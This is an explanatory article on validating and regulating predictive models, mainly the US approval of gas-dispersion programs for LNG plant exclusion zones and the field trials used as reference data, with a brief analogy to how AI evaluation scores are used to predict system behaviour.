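# Validating predictive models against test data before regulators rely on them, and whether AI evaluations can meet the same standard

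## What it means to validate and qualify a predictive model

A predictive model is a calculation or procedure that infers an unobserved outcome from known inputs. Regulators of hazardous industries often depend on such models because they have to assess possible accidents at plants that have not been built. Before accepting a model's results, they can require its developer to compare the predictions with experiments and document the model's errors and limits. Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise a similar problem, because a system's score is used as a guide to how it will behave outside the test.

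Plants that handle liquefied natural gas (LNG) illustrate the difficulty. They keep the gas liquid near its boiling point, about minus 260 degrees Fahrenheit (minus 162 Celsius). If a tank or transfer line fails, the liquid pours out, boils off and forms a cloud of vapour, mostly methane, that drifts on the wind. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes the American safety rules for these plants. Its *Final Environmental Assessment Phast version 8.4* (2023) reports that the cloud can burn at concentrations of 5 to 15 percent methane in air. The bottom of that range is the lower flammability limit (LFL). The rules require an exclusion zone around the plant, where the operator or a government agency legally controls all activities. The size of the zone depends on how far the cloud could travel before it becomes too thin to ignite. Measuring that distance directly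 would mean emptying a tank at the proposed site, so the operator's engineers estimate it with a computer program, and the result determines how much land the operator has to control.

Weather forecasts are much easier to check. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study by an American scientific advisory body, compares two ways of predicting the next day's highest temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Repeating today's figure comes within 14 degrees Fahrenheit on 90 percent of days, while the National Weather Service's forecast comes within 6. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and after a few years they have a long record of hits and misses. The engineers of an LNG plant have no such record for their site.

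### Verification, validation and calibration

Verification means checking that a model does what its specification says. For a computer program, this mostly means confirming that it solves its equations correctly, which analysts do by running it on problems with known answers. Unlike verification, validation requires real-world data, because it compares a model's predictions with measurements of the thing predicted to find the size and direction of the model's errors.

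Many models also contain numbers that theory does not supply. In calibration, analysts adjust these numbers until the model's output agrees with measurements. People easily confuse calibration with validation because both compare predictions with data.

The National Research Council illustrates calibration, validation and verification with a bowling ball. The aim is to predict how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres, but the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model includes only gravity, so the fall time is t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The example treats g as unknown but between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, which gives a fall time from 100 metres of between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. The experimenters calibrate the model by using timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres to narrow the range of g. They validate it by predicting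 the time of the 60-metre drop, which they kept out of the fitting, and finding that the prediction matches the measured time. Verification means checking that the program's output matches the formula for any given value of g.

The model leaves out air friction, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but would for a basketball. Consider a basketball with a mass of 0.62 kilograms, a radius of 12 centimetres and a drag coefficient of 0.5. If the analyst can calibrate the model only with the drops from 10 and 20 metres, setting g to 8.7 m/s² fits both well.

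| Drop height | Fall time with air resistance | Prediction with g = 8.7 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m (used for calibration) | 1.48 s | 1.52 s | +0.04 s |
| 20 m (used for calibration) | 2.17 s | 2.14 s | −0.03 s |
| 60 m (new) | 4.29 s | 3.71 s | −0.58 s |
| 100 m (the answer wanted) | 6.21 s | 4.79 s | −1.42 s |

The program has no bugs and would pass verification at every height. Its errors on the calibration drops are well within the timing error, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds in the Council's example. The fitted value of g also seems plausible because it is within the range the analyst allowed at the start, but the real value is 9.8. The fit lowered g to compensate for the missing air resistance, which works only near the heights that supplied the data. A single drop from the top of the tower would reveal the problem, because the model's error there would be nearly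 six times the standard deviation of the timing error.

A program can also pass validation but fail verification. Suppose the programmer forgets the factor of 2 in the formula, and the analyst lets g take any value during calibration. Calibrating on the bowling ball then gives a g of 4.9, and the faulty program matches every drop, so it passes validation for bowling balls. The error would show up when someone entered the textbook value of g.

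Something like the basketball problem has occurred in LNG siting. PHMSA's web page *Liquefied Natural Gas* divides the calculation into a source-term phase, which covers what happens immediately after the release, and a dispersion phase, which covers how the vapour then spreads through the atmosphere. Weaver's Cove Energy had used a program called SOURCE5 to calculate the source term for a proposed plant in Fall River, Massachusetts, and two residents asked whether this complied with the rules. SOURCE5 was in wide use across the American industry by 2010, when PHMSA replied in *Interpretation Response #PI-10-0021* that operators could no longer use it for this purpose unless they dealt with two deficiencies that British government scientists had found. The program did not accurately represent how a pool of LNG spreads and gives off vapour, or how vapour builds up inside the impoundments that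 catch a spill. Either fault could make the predicted exclusion distance too short. Both faults are in the physics, so a programmer could have checked every line of code against the specification without finding them. And because the dispersion model takes the vaporization rate as an input, the error would have affected its results even if the dispersion model itself was sound.

This is a reason to assess a model's scientific basis separately, before examining the code or the data. PHMSA's advisory bulletin in the Federal Register (2010) recommends a procedure that does so, with a scientific assessment of the physics and mathematics alongside verification and validation.

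### Why a validation result belongs to a use

The National Research Council says that the term "validated model" makes no sense by itself. In its view, a validation statement has to specify the quantity predicted, the accuracy, and the domain of applicability, meaning the conditions over which the predictions hold.

The quantity matters because a model can be good at predicting one output and poor at another. Phast 8.4, the commercial dispersion program that PHMSA assessed in 2023, met all the agreement criteria for the width of the cloud, but in the wind-tunnel trials it underpredicted the other quantities by a factor of two to three. The accuracy required depends on the decision. Someone who needs a fall time to within two seconds might be able to use the ball model uncalibrated, but someone who needs it to within a tenth of a second would have to do much more work.

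Engineers and regulators use the term "context of use" for the decision, the conditions and the range for which somebody wants to rely on a model. The term has a formal definition in the field of medical devices. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) takes that definition from a 2018 engineering standard, where it covers the model's role and scope in answering a particular question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on the same standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who submit simulations as evidence. The guidance applies to models built on physics or other first principles, and FDA slides list standalone statistical and data-driven models as out of scope.

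The domain of applicability is the hardest of these to define. When an analyst interpolates, predicting under conditions similar to those of the existing measurements, there is some reason to expect errors of about the size seen before. Extrapolation, which is prediction under new conditions, is riskier because something the model leaves out may start to matter, as air resistance did for the basketball.

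The line between interpolation and extrapolation is often blurry. The National Research Council extends its example to a better model, which includes air resistance and has measurements for a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball. The model must now predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The height is an extrapolation, since no drop exceeded 60 metres. The softball is harder to classify, because its radius and density lie between those of the tested balls, but its surface is different and none was dropped in the experiments. The Council says that how much extra uncertainty to add for this is an open research question. When a problem has many parameters, virtually any new case falls outside the region that a limited set of experiments covers.

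An LNG cloud depends on many such inputs, including the spill rate, the wind, the stability of the atmosphere and the shape of the ground. Researchers also planned from early on to extrapolate beyond their tests. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory spilled 40 cubic metres of LNG at a time onto water at China Lake, California, in 1980 and 1981, and its *LNG spill experiments* describes the accompanying computer models as a way to predict what would happen under conditions that cannot be tested. This is defensible only because the models are based on physics. Mass and energy balance in large spills as they do in small ones, and the National Research Council thinks physics-based models often give a strong basis for extrapolation. But a model can obey a true law and still leave out a force, as the basketball model did.

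Qualification is the regulator's decision that a model may be relied on for a stated use, within stated limits. The regulator judges whether the verification and validation results are good enough for that use. A model that matches its experiments closely can still fail to qualify if the experiments have little to do with the decision. A mediocre match does not necessarily rule a model out. According to the 2010 bulletin in the Federal Register, predictions outside the expected range may instead change the safety factor, the margin that users add to a prediction to allow for the model's error.

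The Phast case shows how narrow such a decision can be. PHMSA had approved version 6.7 in 2011, and the developer, DNV, had to petition again for version 8.4 because the modelling had changed. PHMSA accepted the new version for calculating vapour dispersion exclusion zones at LNG plants, with an uncertainty factor of two. It also warned that the program may not be appropriate for irregularly shaped pools, for several releases at once, over undulating ground, or in and around large obstructions. An engineer who runs version 8.4 on a spill among closely packed tanks is using it outside the conditions the approval covers.

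Engineers do use models outside the conditions for which they were evaluated. A conference paper, *Evaluation Protocols for Flammable and Toxic Dispersion Models* (2021), reports that reviewers had evaluated the PHMSA-approved models only against LNG spills, while engineers commonly used them for pressurized releases, explosion pressures and heat from fires. PHMSA commissioned further evaluation protocols to cover several of these other hazards. Until someone compares the models with test data for these other uses, their record on LNG spills does not establish whether their predictions are accurate or badly wrong.

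### The two kinds of error

A model that predicts too small a hazard endangers people. If a vapour cloud can reach 600 metres but the model predicts 400, there may be a road or a house in the gap, where a spark could ignite the vapour. Predicting too large a hazard wastes money and land. PHMSA mentions that a larger predicted cloud could force an operator to control a bigger exclusion zone or add design features that hold the vapour back. On a small site, that might be enough to prevent a safe plant from being built.

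An operator who has to buy extra land because a model overpredicts notices at once and has every reason to pay for a second look at the model. Underprediction can go unnoticed for the life of the plant, because most plants never have the spill that would reveal it. Underprediction can also be tempting. In its Fall River letter, PHMSA insisted that the vaporization rate fed into a dispersion model must have a credible scientific basis, since a user could otherwise pick whichever value gave the most favourable exclusion zone.

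So regulators tend to favor overprediction. The American rule requires operators to calculate the distance at which the gas thins to 2.5 percent, half the LFL. When PHMSA compared the two versions of Phast with experiments, the older one slightly underpredicted flammable distance, with a median ratio of predicted to measured distance of 0.96, and the newer one slightly overpredicted it, at 1.09. The agency judged that the change maintained and arguably increased public safety, which seems reasonable for a shift of this size. But models still need validation even with a safety margin, because a safety factor of two protects people only where the model underpredicts the gas concentration by less than a factor of two, and regulators need measurements to find out whether it does.

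### Why an AI evaluation is also a prediction

An AI evaluation is a test from which people infer what an AI system can or will do outside the test. It may consist of exam questions or tasks to carry out on a computer, together with a rule for scoring. The score records what happened in the test, but someone deciding whether to release the system wants to know, for example, what it will do for millions of users, or for one user who means harm. Inferring that from the score is a prediction, just as estimating the reach of a gas cloud is. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from the Stanford University institute HAI, criticizes companies for testing their systems on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claiming broad abilities such as "reasoning". It adds that people treat such scores as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence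 that the proxy works. The terms used for gas dispersion models apply fairly well to AI evaluations. Verification is checking that the scoring program marks answers correctly, and validation is comparing what testers inferred from the score with what the system goes on to do. The same two kinds of error are also possible. An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability, so that a developer releases a system it should have held back, or it can indicate a danger that doesn't exist and keep a useful system from people who would have benefited from it.

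## The United States approval rule for gas-dispersion models

The American rule on gas-dispersion models is section 193.2059 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It names two computer models that an operator may use to calculate how far a flammable cloud would travel, sets most of their input values, and covers all other models in one sentence.

The first model named in the rule, DEGADIS, is an integral model, which describes the cloud by a few overall quantities, such as its width and height, and calculates how they change as the cloud moves downwind. The second, FEM3A, calculates the flow in three dimensions. Under the rule as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), operators may use FEM3A to account for the extra dilution when tanks and dikes disturb the wind. They may use another model only if it takes into account the same physical factors as these two, has been "validated by experimental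 test data", and is approved by PHMSA's Administrator.

Operators have little choice over the inputs. They must calculate the distance to an average gas concentration of 2.5 percent, half a metre above the ground. For the weather, they can use conditions from local records that give longer distances than the site's other weather at least 90 percent of the time. If their model predicts longer distances in light winds, they can instead use a standard set of conditions: a wind of 2.01 metres per second at a height of 10 metres, 50 percent humidity, the region's average temperature and atmospheric stability class F. Class F describes very stable air, as on a clear, calm night, when little turbulence dilutes the gas.

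The rule also sets the surface roughness, a length that expresses how strongly the ground slows and stirs the wind, at 0.03 metres. An operator may use a higher value only where vegetation is dense both upwind and downwind and the cloud is more than ten times as tall as the obstacles in its path. The size of the spill comes from an industry standard, the 2001 edition of the National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 59A.

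PHMSA's *Liquefied Natural Gas Regulations* summarizes the 1997 amendment that replaced the rule's earlier method for vapour clouds with one based on DEGADIS, and its method for heat from fires with one based on a program called LNGFIRE. The siting requirements cover plants designed, built, moved or significantly altered since March 31, 2000.

The sentence on alternative models sets no minimum number of experiments and no measure of agreement, so a developer could not have known from the rule alone how good a match PHMSA wanted. The agency published guidance on this in 2010, 13 years after DEGADIS became part of the rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which authorizes LNG import and export terminals, did not publish an evaluation of DEGADIS under the new procedure until July 2011.

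### The model evaluation protocol

The procedure began with the NFPA committee responsible for standard 59A, which, according to the 2010 bulletin in the Federal Register, wanted a tool for judging whether a dispersion model was suitable for LNG. The committee gave the job to the Fire Protection Research Foundation, a nonprofit that does research for the NFPA, and the foundation hired the Health and Safety Laboratory, the research agency of Britain's workplace safety regulator. A panel that included members from PHMSA, FERC, the Coast Guard and Sandia National Laboratories commented on the drafts. M. J. Ivings and colleagues at the Health and Safety Laboratory published the resulting model evaluation protocol in April 2007.

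Before adopting the protocol, PHMSA paid the National Association of State Fire Marshals to convene its own experts, who reviewed it independently and reported in January 2009. Bulletin ADB-10-07, issued in August 2010, recommends the protocol with changes that respond to concerns from the fire marshals and FERC.

The protocol begins with a scientific assessment. The assessor sends the model's developer a questionnaire and reads the papers, reports and user guides that describe the model, to establish what physics it contains, how it turns that physics into equations and how it solves them. The assessor also considers the model from the user's point of view. Much of the information the bulletin requires at this stage is about the model's weaknesses. Developers should state how well their model copes with winds below 2 metres per second, very stable air, sloping ground and obstacles, and whether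 it can handle long, trench-shaped pools or several sources of vapour at once. They should finish with a summary of the limits within which the model applies.

The next step is verification, for which the assessor asks the developer for evidence and then judges it. The Phast petition is one example. PHMSA's *Final Environmental Assessment* reports that DNV, the developer, had compared the program's results for a simple ground-level plume and for a horizontal jet of air with exact mathematical solutions, and found them identical. For some of the newer parts DNV had no exact solution to use, so it compared Phast with HEGADAS, a heavy-gas program developed by Shell. This is weaker evidence, since both programs could contain the same mistake.

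Validation involves running the model on a database of wind-tunnel experiments and large field trials. A developer does not have to run every case. For example, Phast cannot represent obstacles or uneven ground, so DNV ran it only on the trials over open, level terrain.

The findings from all three stages go into a model evaluation report, which either the developer or an independent body may complete. The report has a fixed layout, with a section for each stage and others for general information, ease of use and administrative details, so readers can compare two models point by point and easily spot a missing answer.

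Ivings and colleagues revised the protocol in 2016, and some of the changes affect a model's apparent accuracy. Researchers in these trials place gas sensors in arcs at set distances from the spill, and a common test compares the highest concentration measured on an arc with the highest one predicted. The real peak may have passed between two sensors, so a model that reports the concentration along the cloud's centreline could appear to overpredict because no sensor measured the centreline. The second edition therefore takes the predicted maximum only from points where a sensor recorded data. It also has developers model wind-tunnel experiments at the size of the tunnel, because scaling the results up to full size adds uncertainty.

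### What the 2010 bulletin added

A developer can make a model match an experiment by choosing convenient inputs, sometimes unintentionally. Nobody knows the exact evaporation rate of a pool in a field trial, or the exact wind at every point in the cloud. Most of the bulletin's additions call for the developer to vary such inputs and show how much the model's results change.

The source of the vapour gets the most attention. If the model has its own method for calculating how a pool spreads and evaporates, the developer should normally use it, since engineers will probably use it too. Developers who use a simplified source instead have to justify it and test other values. The tests should include a pool that forms instantly and gives off vapour exactly as fast as liquid arrives, at evaporation rates of 0.085 and 0.167 kilograms per square metre per second. For a leak of 100 kilograms per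 second, the lower rate implies a pool of about 1,180 square metres and the higher rate implies about 600. The same mass of gas enters the air each second in both cases, but at the lower rate it starts out spread over about twice the area.

The simulated wind should match the experimenters' records as closely as possible and be fully established before the spill begins. Developers should also vary the surface roughness. If a model calculates the flow within a box of air, they need to show that the edges of the box are too far away to affect the cloud, or test how much the treatment of the edges affects the results.

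Programs of this type divide the air into small cells, and the size of the cells can change the result. The bulletin therefore calls for a grid sensitivity analysis, in which the developer repeats the calculation with finer cells until the result stops changing much. Where that would take too much computation, refining the cells only in the regions of interest may be acceptable. If a program offers several suitable ways of representing turbulence, the developer should try a range of them.

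The bulletin also changes what applicants submit. PHMSA wants performance figures for each experiment and data point as well as the averages, so that reviewers can see poor results that an average would obscure. Graphs should show the uncertainty in both the predictions and the measurements. The applicant should list every simulation with its inputs and results, and include all relevant input and output files. A reviewer who has the program can then repeat a run and check whether the results match.

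In its sensitivity analysis for Phast 8.4, DNV varied the inputs for seven trials, using ranges from FERC's evaluation of DEGADIS. Surface roughness had the largest effect in every trial except one at Maplin Sands in England, where wind speed mattered very slightly more. Rougher ground always lowered the predicted concentration. PHMSA noticed that the protocol's roughness values are generally low, which raises the predicted concentrations and may make the model look more conservative than it is.

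The siting rule requires a surface roughness of 30 millimetres, 150 times the 0.2 millimetres that the protocol sets for the China Lake trials. In its tests on the LNG trials, DNV used no value above 10 millimetres. PHMSA considers that the 30-millimetre value generally gives reasonable or conservative results when a cloud drifts over land. That may well be right, but the LNG trials support it only indirectly because they took place over much smoother surfaces.

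A footnote in the bulletin exempts developers from quantifying the uncertainty that comes from a model's physical assumptions, provided they state these limitations clearly in the scientific assessment. The exemption is understandable, since there is no obvious way to quantify the effect of physics that a model lacks. But an applicant can complete every sensitivity test and still know little about how the model would fail in unfamiliar conditions. In the basketball example, varying the inputs would not have exposed the missing air resistance, because no input controlled it. To learn about such failures, PHMSA has to depend on the scientific assessment and on experiments that happen to expose the missing physics.

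The advisory bulletin is guidance and doesn't bind applicants. It describes its requests as suggested practices that may need changing in individual cases. A developer may show that a model is suitable by any other appropriate means, subject to the Administrator's approval. This flexibility helps developers whose models don't fit the questionnaire, but it also leaves a good deal to the Administrator's judgement, because the binding text sets no score that a model must reach.

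### Approving a program that keeps changing

PHMSA approved Phast versions 6.6 and 6.7 together on October 7, 2011, a little over a year after the bulletin. The two versions gave practically the same results. DNV kept developing the program, but the approval covered only the versions PHMSA had reviewed. Engineers calculating an exclusion zone for an American plant therefore had to keep using an old version while DNV's other customers moved to newer ones.

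By the next decision, this was causing problems. Version 6.7 might not install on Windows 10 or 11, so its users had to keep older computers running and protect them from security breaches. DNV maintained the version because of the American rule, but was losing the staff who knew how to support it. DNV petitioned for approval of version 8.4 on September 4, 2020. PHMSA completed its assessment more than two and a half years later, in May 2023, and recorded no public comments on the draft.

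The agency has a faster route for programs it has already approved, and it distinguishes minor changes from major ones. Minor changes must not affect the dispersion predictions. They include bug fixes, a new user interface, support for new hardware and alterations to parts of the program unrelated to LNG dispersion. To confirm that the predictions are unaffected, the developer reruns six cases from the validation database: four field trials (Burro 8, Coyote 5, Falcon 1 and Thorney Island 47) and two wind-tunnel tests (CHRC Case B and BA-Hamburg DAT223).

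A major change improves the model's science and produces a significant difference at one or more of the points where the database has a measurement. PHMSA's threshold for a significant difference depends on how much gas the model predicts at that point. The threshold is a relative difference of 1 percent for predictions above 10 percent gas by volume, and an absolute difference of 0.1 percentage points for predictions of 10 percent or less.

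| Prediction in the approved version | Change that counts as significant | Relative size of that change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% gas | 0.2 points | 1% |
| 10% gas | 0.1 points | 1% |
| 5% gas (the LFL) | 0.1 points | 2% |
| 2.5% gas (the rule's endpoint) | 0.1 points | 4% |

These limits are strict for models whose predictions often differ from the measurements by tens of percent. They are meant to detect changes in the program, and a change can count as major even if it makes the model more accurate. After a major change, the developer has to rerun all the cases in the database and submit a log of the changes, with separate parts on the science, the verification and the validation.

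Version 8.4 clearly fell into the major category. DNV had rewritten how the program passes vapour from an evaporating pool into the cloud, which now starts at the pool's upwind edge instead of its centre. DNV had also added spreading along the wind direction, replaced the software that solves the equations and built a new model for tanks that burst all at once. Verification results from version 6.7 could still count for the core of the dispersion model, which had not changed.

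The old and new versions of the model were hard to compare because the protocol had also changed. PHMSA had judged the older version against the protocol's first edition, with version 11 of the database. Version 12 has ten more data points from field trials, includes very low concentrations that version 11 excluded, and corrects some of the averaging periods for Burro 8. The agency concluded that the two sets of scores were not strictly equivalent. The older version's distances to the LFL had also been calculated at 4.4 percent methane instead of 5, and a decade later PHMSA wrote that the reason was unknown. It had to ask DNV to run the new version at 4.4 percent too. The choice affected every distance in the comparison, so the missing explanation is a good argument for keeping complete records.

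Some of PHMSA's conditions for accepting version 8.4 address gaps in the validation. The LNG trials were all spills onto water, which keeps heating the liquid at a fairly steady rate. On land, the ground cools under the pool, so the vapour comes off fast at first and then more slowly. The agency therefore recommends evaluating the source term separately before using the program for spills on land or for pressurized releases.

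Because new versions need re-approval, the people calculating American exclusion zones went almost 12 years without being able to use improvements that DNV had already made. PHMSA thought the inconvenience of the old version would cause only small delays compared with the time it takes to build a plant. A slow review is tolerable when the underlying physics stays the same and projects take years, but it would be much harder to accept for a product that its developer replaces every few months.

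### Other hazards and other agencies

An LNG plant can also contain toxic or pressurized substances, and a release may end in an explosion or a fire. The 2021 conference paper on evaluation protocols, discussed earlier, describes PHMSA's effort to extend the method to such hazards. Each hazard needs its own protocol because the quantity to predict is different. Assessors need pressure measurements for an explosion model and measurements of the heat reaching nearby people and buildings for a fire model.

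Toxic clouds are a harder extension than they seem. The model still predicts a gas concentration, but a toxic gas can be dangerous at a few parts per million, thousands of times more dilute than a flammable cloud, and different parts of the model matter at that range. PHMSA points out that spreading along the wind has little effect on the distance to 2.5 percent methane but becomes most important at parts-per-million levels. The re-approval thresholds are also too coarse for toxic gases. A prediction could rise from 100 to 900 parts per million (0.01 to 0.09 percent) without reaching the 0.1-percentage-point threshold. That change hardly matters for LNG vapour, but for a toxic gas it could determine whether people have to leave their homes.

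The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a comparable rule for models of ordinary air pollution, in Appendix W to Part 51 of Title 40. It lists preferred models and allows an alternative in three ways. An applicant can show that the alternative gives practically the same concentrations as the preferred model, or that it performs better against measured air quality for the given application. If no preferred model suits the case, the applicant must show, among other things, that the alternative has a sound scientific basis and is not inappropriately biased towards underestimates.

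The second route has no equivalent in the LNG rule. PHMSA requires a new model to cover the same physics as DEGADIS and to have a satisfactory record against experiments, but not to outperform DEGADIS. The EPA can ask for more because power stations and factories emit pollution every day and monitors can measure it downwind.

### The rule under revision

PHMSA is now rewriting the regulations that contain section 193.2059. It began in May 2025 with an advance notice in the Federal Register (2025), which asked the industry about adopting a newer edition of NFPA 59A. None of the notice's questions dealt specifically with the approval of dispersion models, but one asked whether any of the agency's published interpretations cost more than their safety value justifies, and whether others should be added to the regulations. One of these interpretations is the 2010 letter about the SOURCE5 program,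 which PHMSA relied on again in the Phast assessment to require that any source-term model have a suitable basis.

The proposed rule followed on October 28, 2026. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) describes the 2001 edition of NFPA 59A as seven editions out of date and proposes to adopt the 2026 edition with some changes, including one to the design spill assumptions in hazard modelling. That last change could alter exclusion zones even if every dispersion model stayed the same, because a larger assumed spill generally produces a longer cloud. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new technologies that the rule would allow would save $100 million a year, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Targets Faster LNG Expansion with Proposed Regulatory Overhaul*.

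For siting, PHMSA plans to incorporate the prescriptive requirements in chapter 5 of the new standard and add provisions on hazard analyses and exclusion zones. Operators could instead choose a quantitative risk assessment, which considers both how likely accidents are and how far their effects would reach. National Law Review's *PHMSA Proposes Comprehensive Revisions to Safety Regulations for LNG Facilities* (2026) adds that PHMSA wants to delete all references to the 2001 edition, so section 193.2059 could not keep its present wording.

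The agency also intends to codify or eliminate its non-binding guidance on siting. That guidance includes Bulletin ADB-10-07, which, together with the protocol it recommends, contains most of the detail about what "validated" means. Codifying the procedure would give developers more certainty, but it could fix one edition of the protocol in law, as happened with NFPA 59A. Comments are due by January 4, 2027. The new siting requirements would apply only to plants designed, built or significantly altered at least five years after the final rule is published, so a rule published in 2027 would not change the siting of new plants until 2032.

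## The field trials and wind-tunnel tests used as reference data

After the Health and Safety Laboratory wrote the protocol, the Fire Protection Research Foundation paid it to create the validation database as well, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *LNG source term models for hazard analysis*. The first version appeared in 2008. The database covers 33 experiments, 15 outdoors and 18 in wind tunnels. The most recent outdoor trial was in 1987.

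### The field trials

In his University of Maryland master's thesis, *Evaluation of Fire Dynamics Simulator for Liquefied Natural Gas Vapor Dispersion Hazards*, Kohout (2011) described all 33 experiments and simulated each one with the fire-modelling program FDS. His figures for the field trials are below. The stability classes start at A, for very turbulent air, and later letters mean calmer, more stable air.

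| Trial | Year | Amount released | Release rate | Average wind | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maplin Sands 27 | 1980 | 12.6 m³ LNG | 2.8–3.2 m³/min | 5.6 m/s | C–D |
| Maplin Sands 34 | 1980 | 10.2 m³ LNG | 3.0 m³/min | 8.5 m/s | D |
| Maplin Sands 35 | 1980 | 18.3 m³ LNG | 3.8–4.7 m³/min | 9.6 m/s | D |
| Burro 3 | 1980 | 34.0 m³ LNG | 12.2 m³/min | 5.4 m/s | B |
| Burro 7 | 1980 | 39.4 m³ LNG | 13.6 m³/min | 8.4 m/s | D |
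| Burro 8 | 1980 | 28.4 m³ LNG | 16.0 m³/min | 1.8 m/s | E |
| Burro 9 | 1980 | 24.2 m³ LNG | 18.4 m³/min | 5.7 m/s | D |
| Coyote 3 | 1981 | 14.6 m³ LNG | 13.5 m³/min | 6.0 m/s | B–C |
| Coyote 5 | 1981 | 28.0 m³ LNG | 17.1 m³/min | 9.7 m/s | C–D |
| Coyote 6 | 1981 | 22.8 m³ LNG | 16.6 m³/min | 4.6 m/s | D |
| Falcon 1 | 1987 | 66.4 m³ LNG | 28.7 m³/min | 1.7 m/s | G |
| Falcon 3 | 1987 | 50.7 m³ LNG | 18.9 m³/min | 4.1 m/s | D |
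| Falcon 4 | 1987 | 44.9 m³ LNG | 8.7 m³/min | 5.2 m/s | D–E |
| Thorney Island 45 | 1982–84 | 4,855 kg Freon and nitrogen | 10.67 kg/s | 2.3 m/s | E–F |
| Thorney Island 47 | 1982–84 | 4,752 kg Freon and nitrogen | 10.22 kg/s | 1.5 m/s | F |

Shell ran the Maplin Sands trials off Foulness Island, about 50 miles east of London, where it spilled LNG and propane onto the shallow sea. For safety and good data, it needed an offshore wind of 2 to 8 metres per second. Such winds mostly came at low tide, so Shell built a low dike 300 metres across to keep 30 centimetres of seawater under the spill. About 200 gas sensors stood on floating pontoons, in arcs 58 to 650 metres from the spill.

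The Lawrence Livermore laboratory ran the Burro and Coyote spill trials at China Lake with the Naval Weapons Center. The LNG fell onto a pond about 58 metres across. In the Burro series, 25 masts carried gas sensors at heights of about 1, 3 and 8 metres, in arcs 57, 140, 400 and 800 metres from the spill. In the Coyote series, the researchers also set fire to some of the clouds.

Livermore held the Falcon trials at Frenchman Flat, a dry lake bed in Nevada, to test whether a fence could hold vapour back. An 8.7-metre-high fence enclosed the pond, and a taller panel upwind stirred the air roughly as a storage tank would.

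At Thorney Island, a disused airfield on the south coast of England, the Health and Safety Executive released a mixture of Freon and nitrogen from a duct at ground level. The mixture is heavier than air without being cold, and it was released at a known rate, whereas in an LNG trial researchers have to estimate how fast the pool boiled.

The five series included about 60 releases, counting only the continuous ones at Thorney Island, and the database uses 15 of them. Many of Shell's early spills were too small to be useful. In others, the wind carried the cloud away from the sensors or the cloud caught fire too soon. Falcon 5 also ignited, and Coyote 7 recorded no gas data.

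### The wind-tunnel tests

A wind tunnel provides a steady wind, and researchers can put a model tank or fence in it. The Chemical Hazards Research Center at the University of Arkansas released carbon dioxide in a 1:150 model of a typical LNG installation between 2004 and 2006. It tested open ground, a dike, and a tank inside a dike. The University of Hamburg's experiments, known as BA-Hamburg, used sulphur hexafluoride at a scale of 1:164. The Hamburg researchers ran 133 tests, but the database includes only 12 because the full set would have far outnumbered the field trials. Two of the 12 are over open ground, six have fences and four are on slopes. The remaining wind-tunnel tests in the database are three from a series called BA-TNO.

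Researchers convert measurements from the Arkansas tunnel to those for a full-size plant by multiplying lengths by 150, wind speeds by the square root of 150 and gas flows by 150 to the power 5/2. A wind of 0.4 metres per second in the tunnel therefore represents 4.9 metres per second outdoors, and a flow of 0.0339 cubic metres per minute represents 9,341. These factors keep the weight of the gas and the force of the wind in the same proportion at both scales.

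Other properties of the flow do not scale as neatly. In earlier tests over a smooth floor, the Arkansas researchers found that the air near the floor lost its turbulence, so they fixed small blocks to the floor to restore it. If a developer's simulation of the full-size cloud disagrees with the scaled-up measurements, the model or the scaling may be wrong. The 2016 edition of the protocol removes this uncertainty by having developers simulate the tunnel itself.

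The drawback of this change is that a program could match a cloud a few metres long using tiny grid cells, but do worse with the larger cells that are practical for a whole site. Kohout had simulated the tunnel tests only at full size because he wanted to see how FDS performed with cells suited to real plants. The tunnel gases are also heavy at room temperature, so these tests don't measure how the ground warms a cold cloud and makes it lighter.

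### Measuring a moving cloud

The measured maximum for an arc is the highest reading from any of its sensors at any moment as the cloud passes. In the trials over open ground, that reading nearly always came from one of the lowest sensors, typically a metre up. The American siting rule uses the concentration at half a metre, where a heavy cloud is usually more concentrated, so the field data do not directly test predictions at that height.

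The result also depends on the averaging time. Suppose a sensor meets 10 percent methane for 10 seconds out of every 40 and clean air otherwise. The 40-second average is only 2.5 percent, which would not burn, but a spark during those 10 seconds could ignite the gas. Short averages therefore suit fire hazards. Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Liquefied Gaseous Fuels Safety and Environmental Control Assessment Program* (1982) reports that the concentration in the Burro trials fluctuated so much that the flammable area would extend beyond the line where the average equals the LFL. Livermore's maps of the Burro clouds use 10-second averages, partly because some of its sensors responded more slowly than others. For a toxic gas, a longer average may make more sense, since the harm depends on how much a person breathes in over several minutes.

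Choosing which prediction to compare with the measured maximum is harder than it sounds. Gant, Coldrick and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Alternative Dispersion Model Validation Methods*, tried three ways with DRIFT, a program that British regulators use for land-use planning:

- the highest concentration anywhere on the arc, usually at ground level on the centreline
- the highest concentration at the height of the lowest sensors
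- the highest concentration at the actual positions of the sensors

For Maplin Sands 27, DRIFT predicted about twice as much gas at the sea surface close to the spill as it did a metre up. At the sensor positions it predicted almost none on most arcs, because the narrow cloud it predicted passed between them. Across four series of trials, the first method made DRIFT appear to overpredict on average, and the other two made it appear to underpredict. It met the protocol's acceptance criteria with the first two methods but not with the third.

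The mismatch arises because real clouds meander. As the wind swings, a narrow stream of concentrated gas can reach one sensor after another, and the measured maximum is the highest reading, whenever it occurs. DRIFT predicts the average over many hypothetical repeats of the release, and its cloud stays narrow when the averaging time is short. When Gant and his co-workers added sideways meandering to the predictions, the agreement improved, but DRIFT still underpredicted Maplin Sands 27 by a factor of about three.

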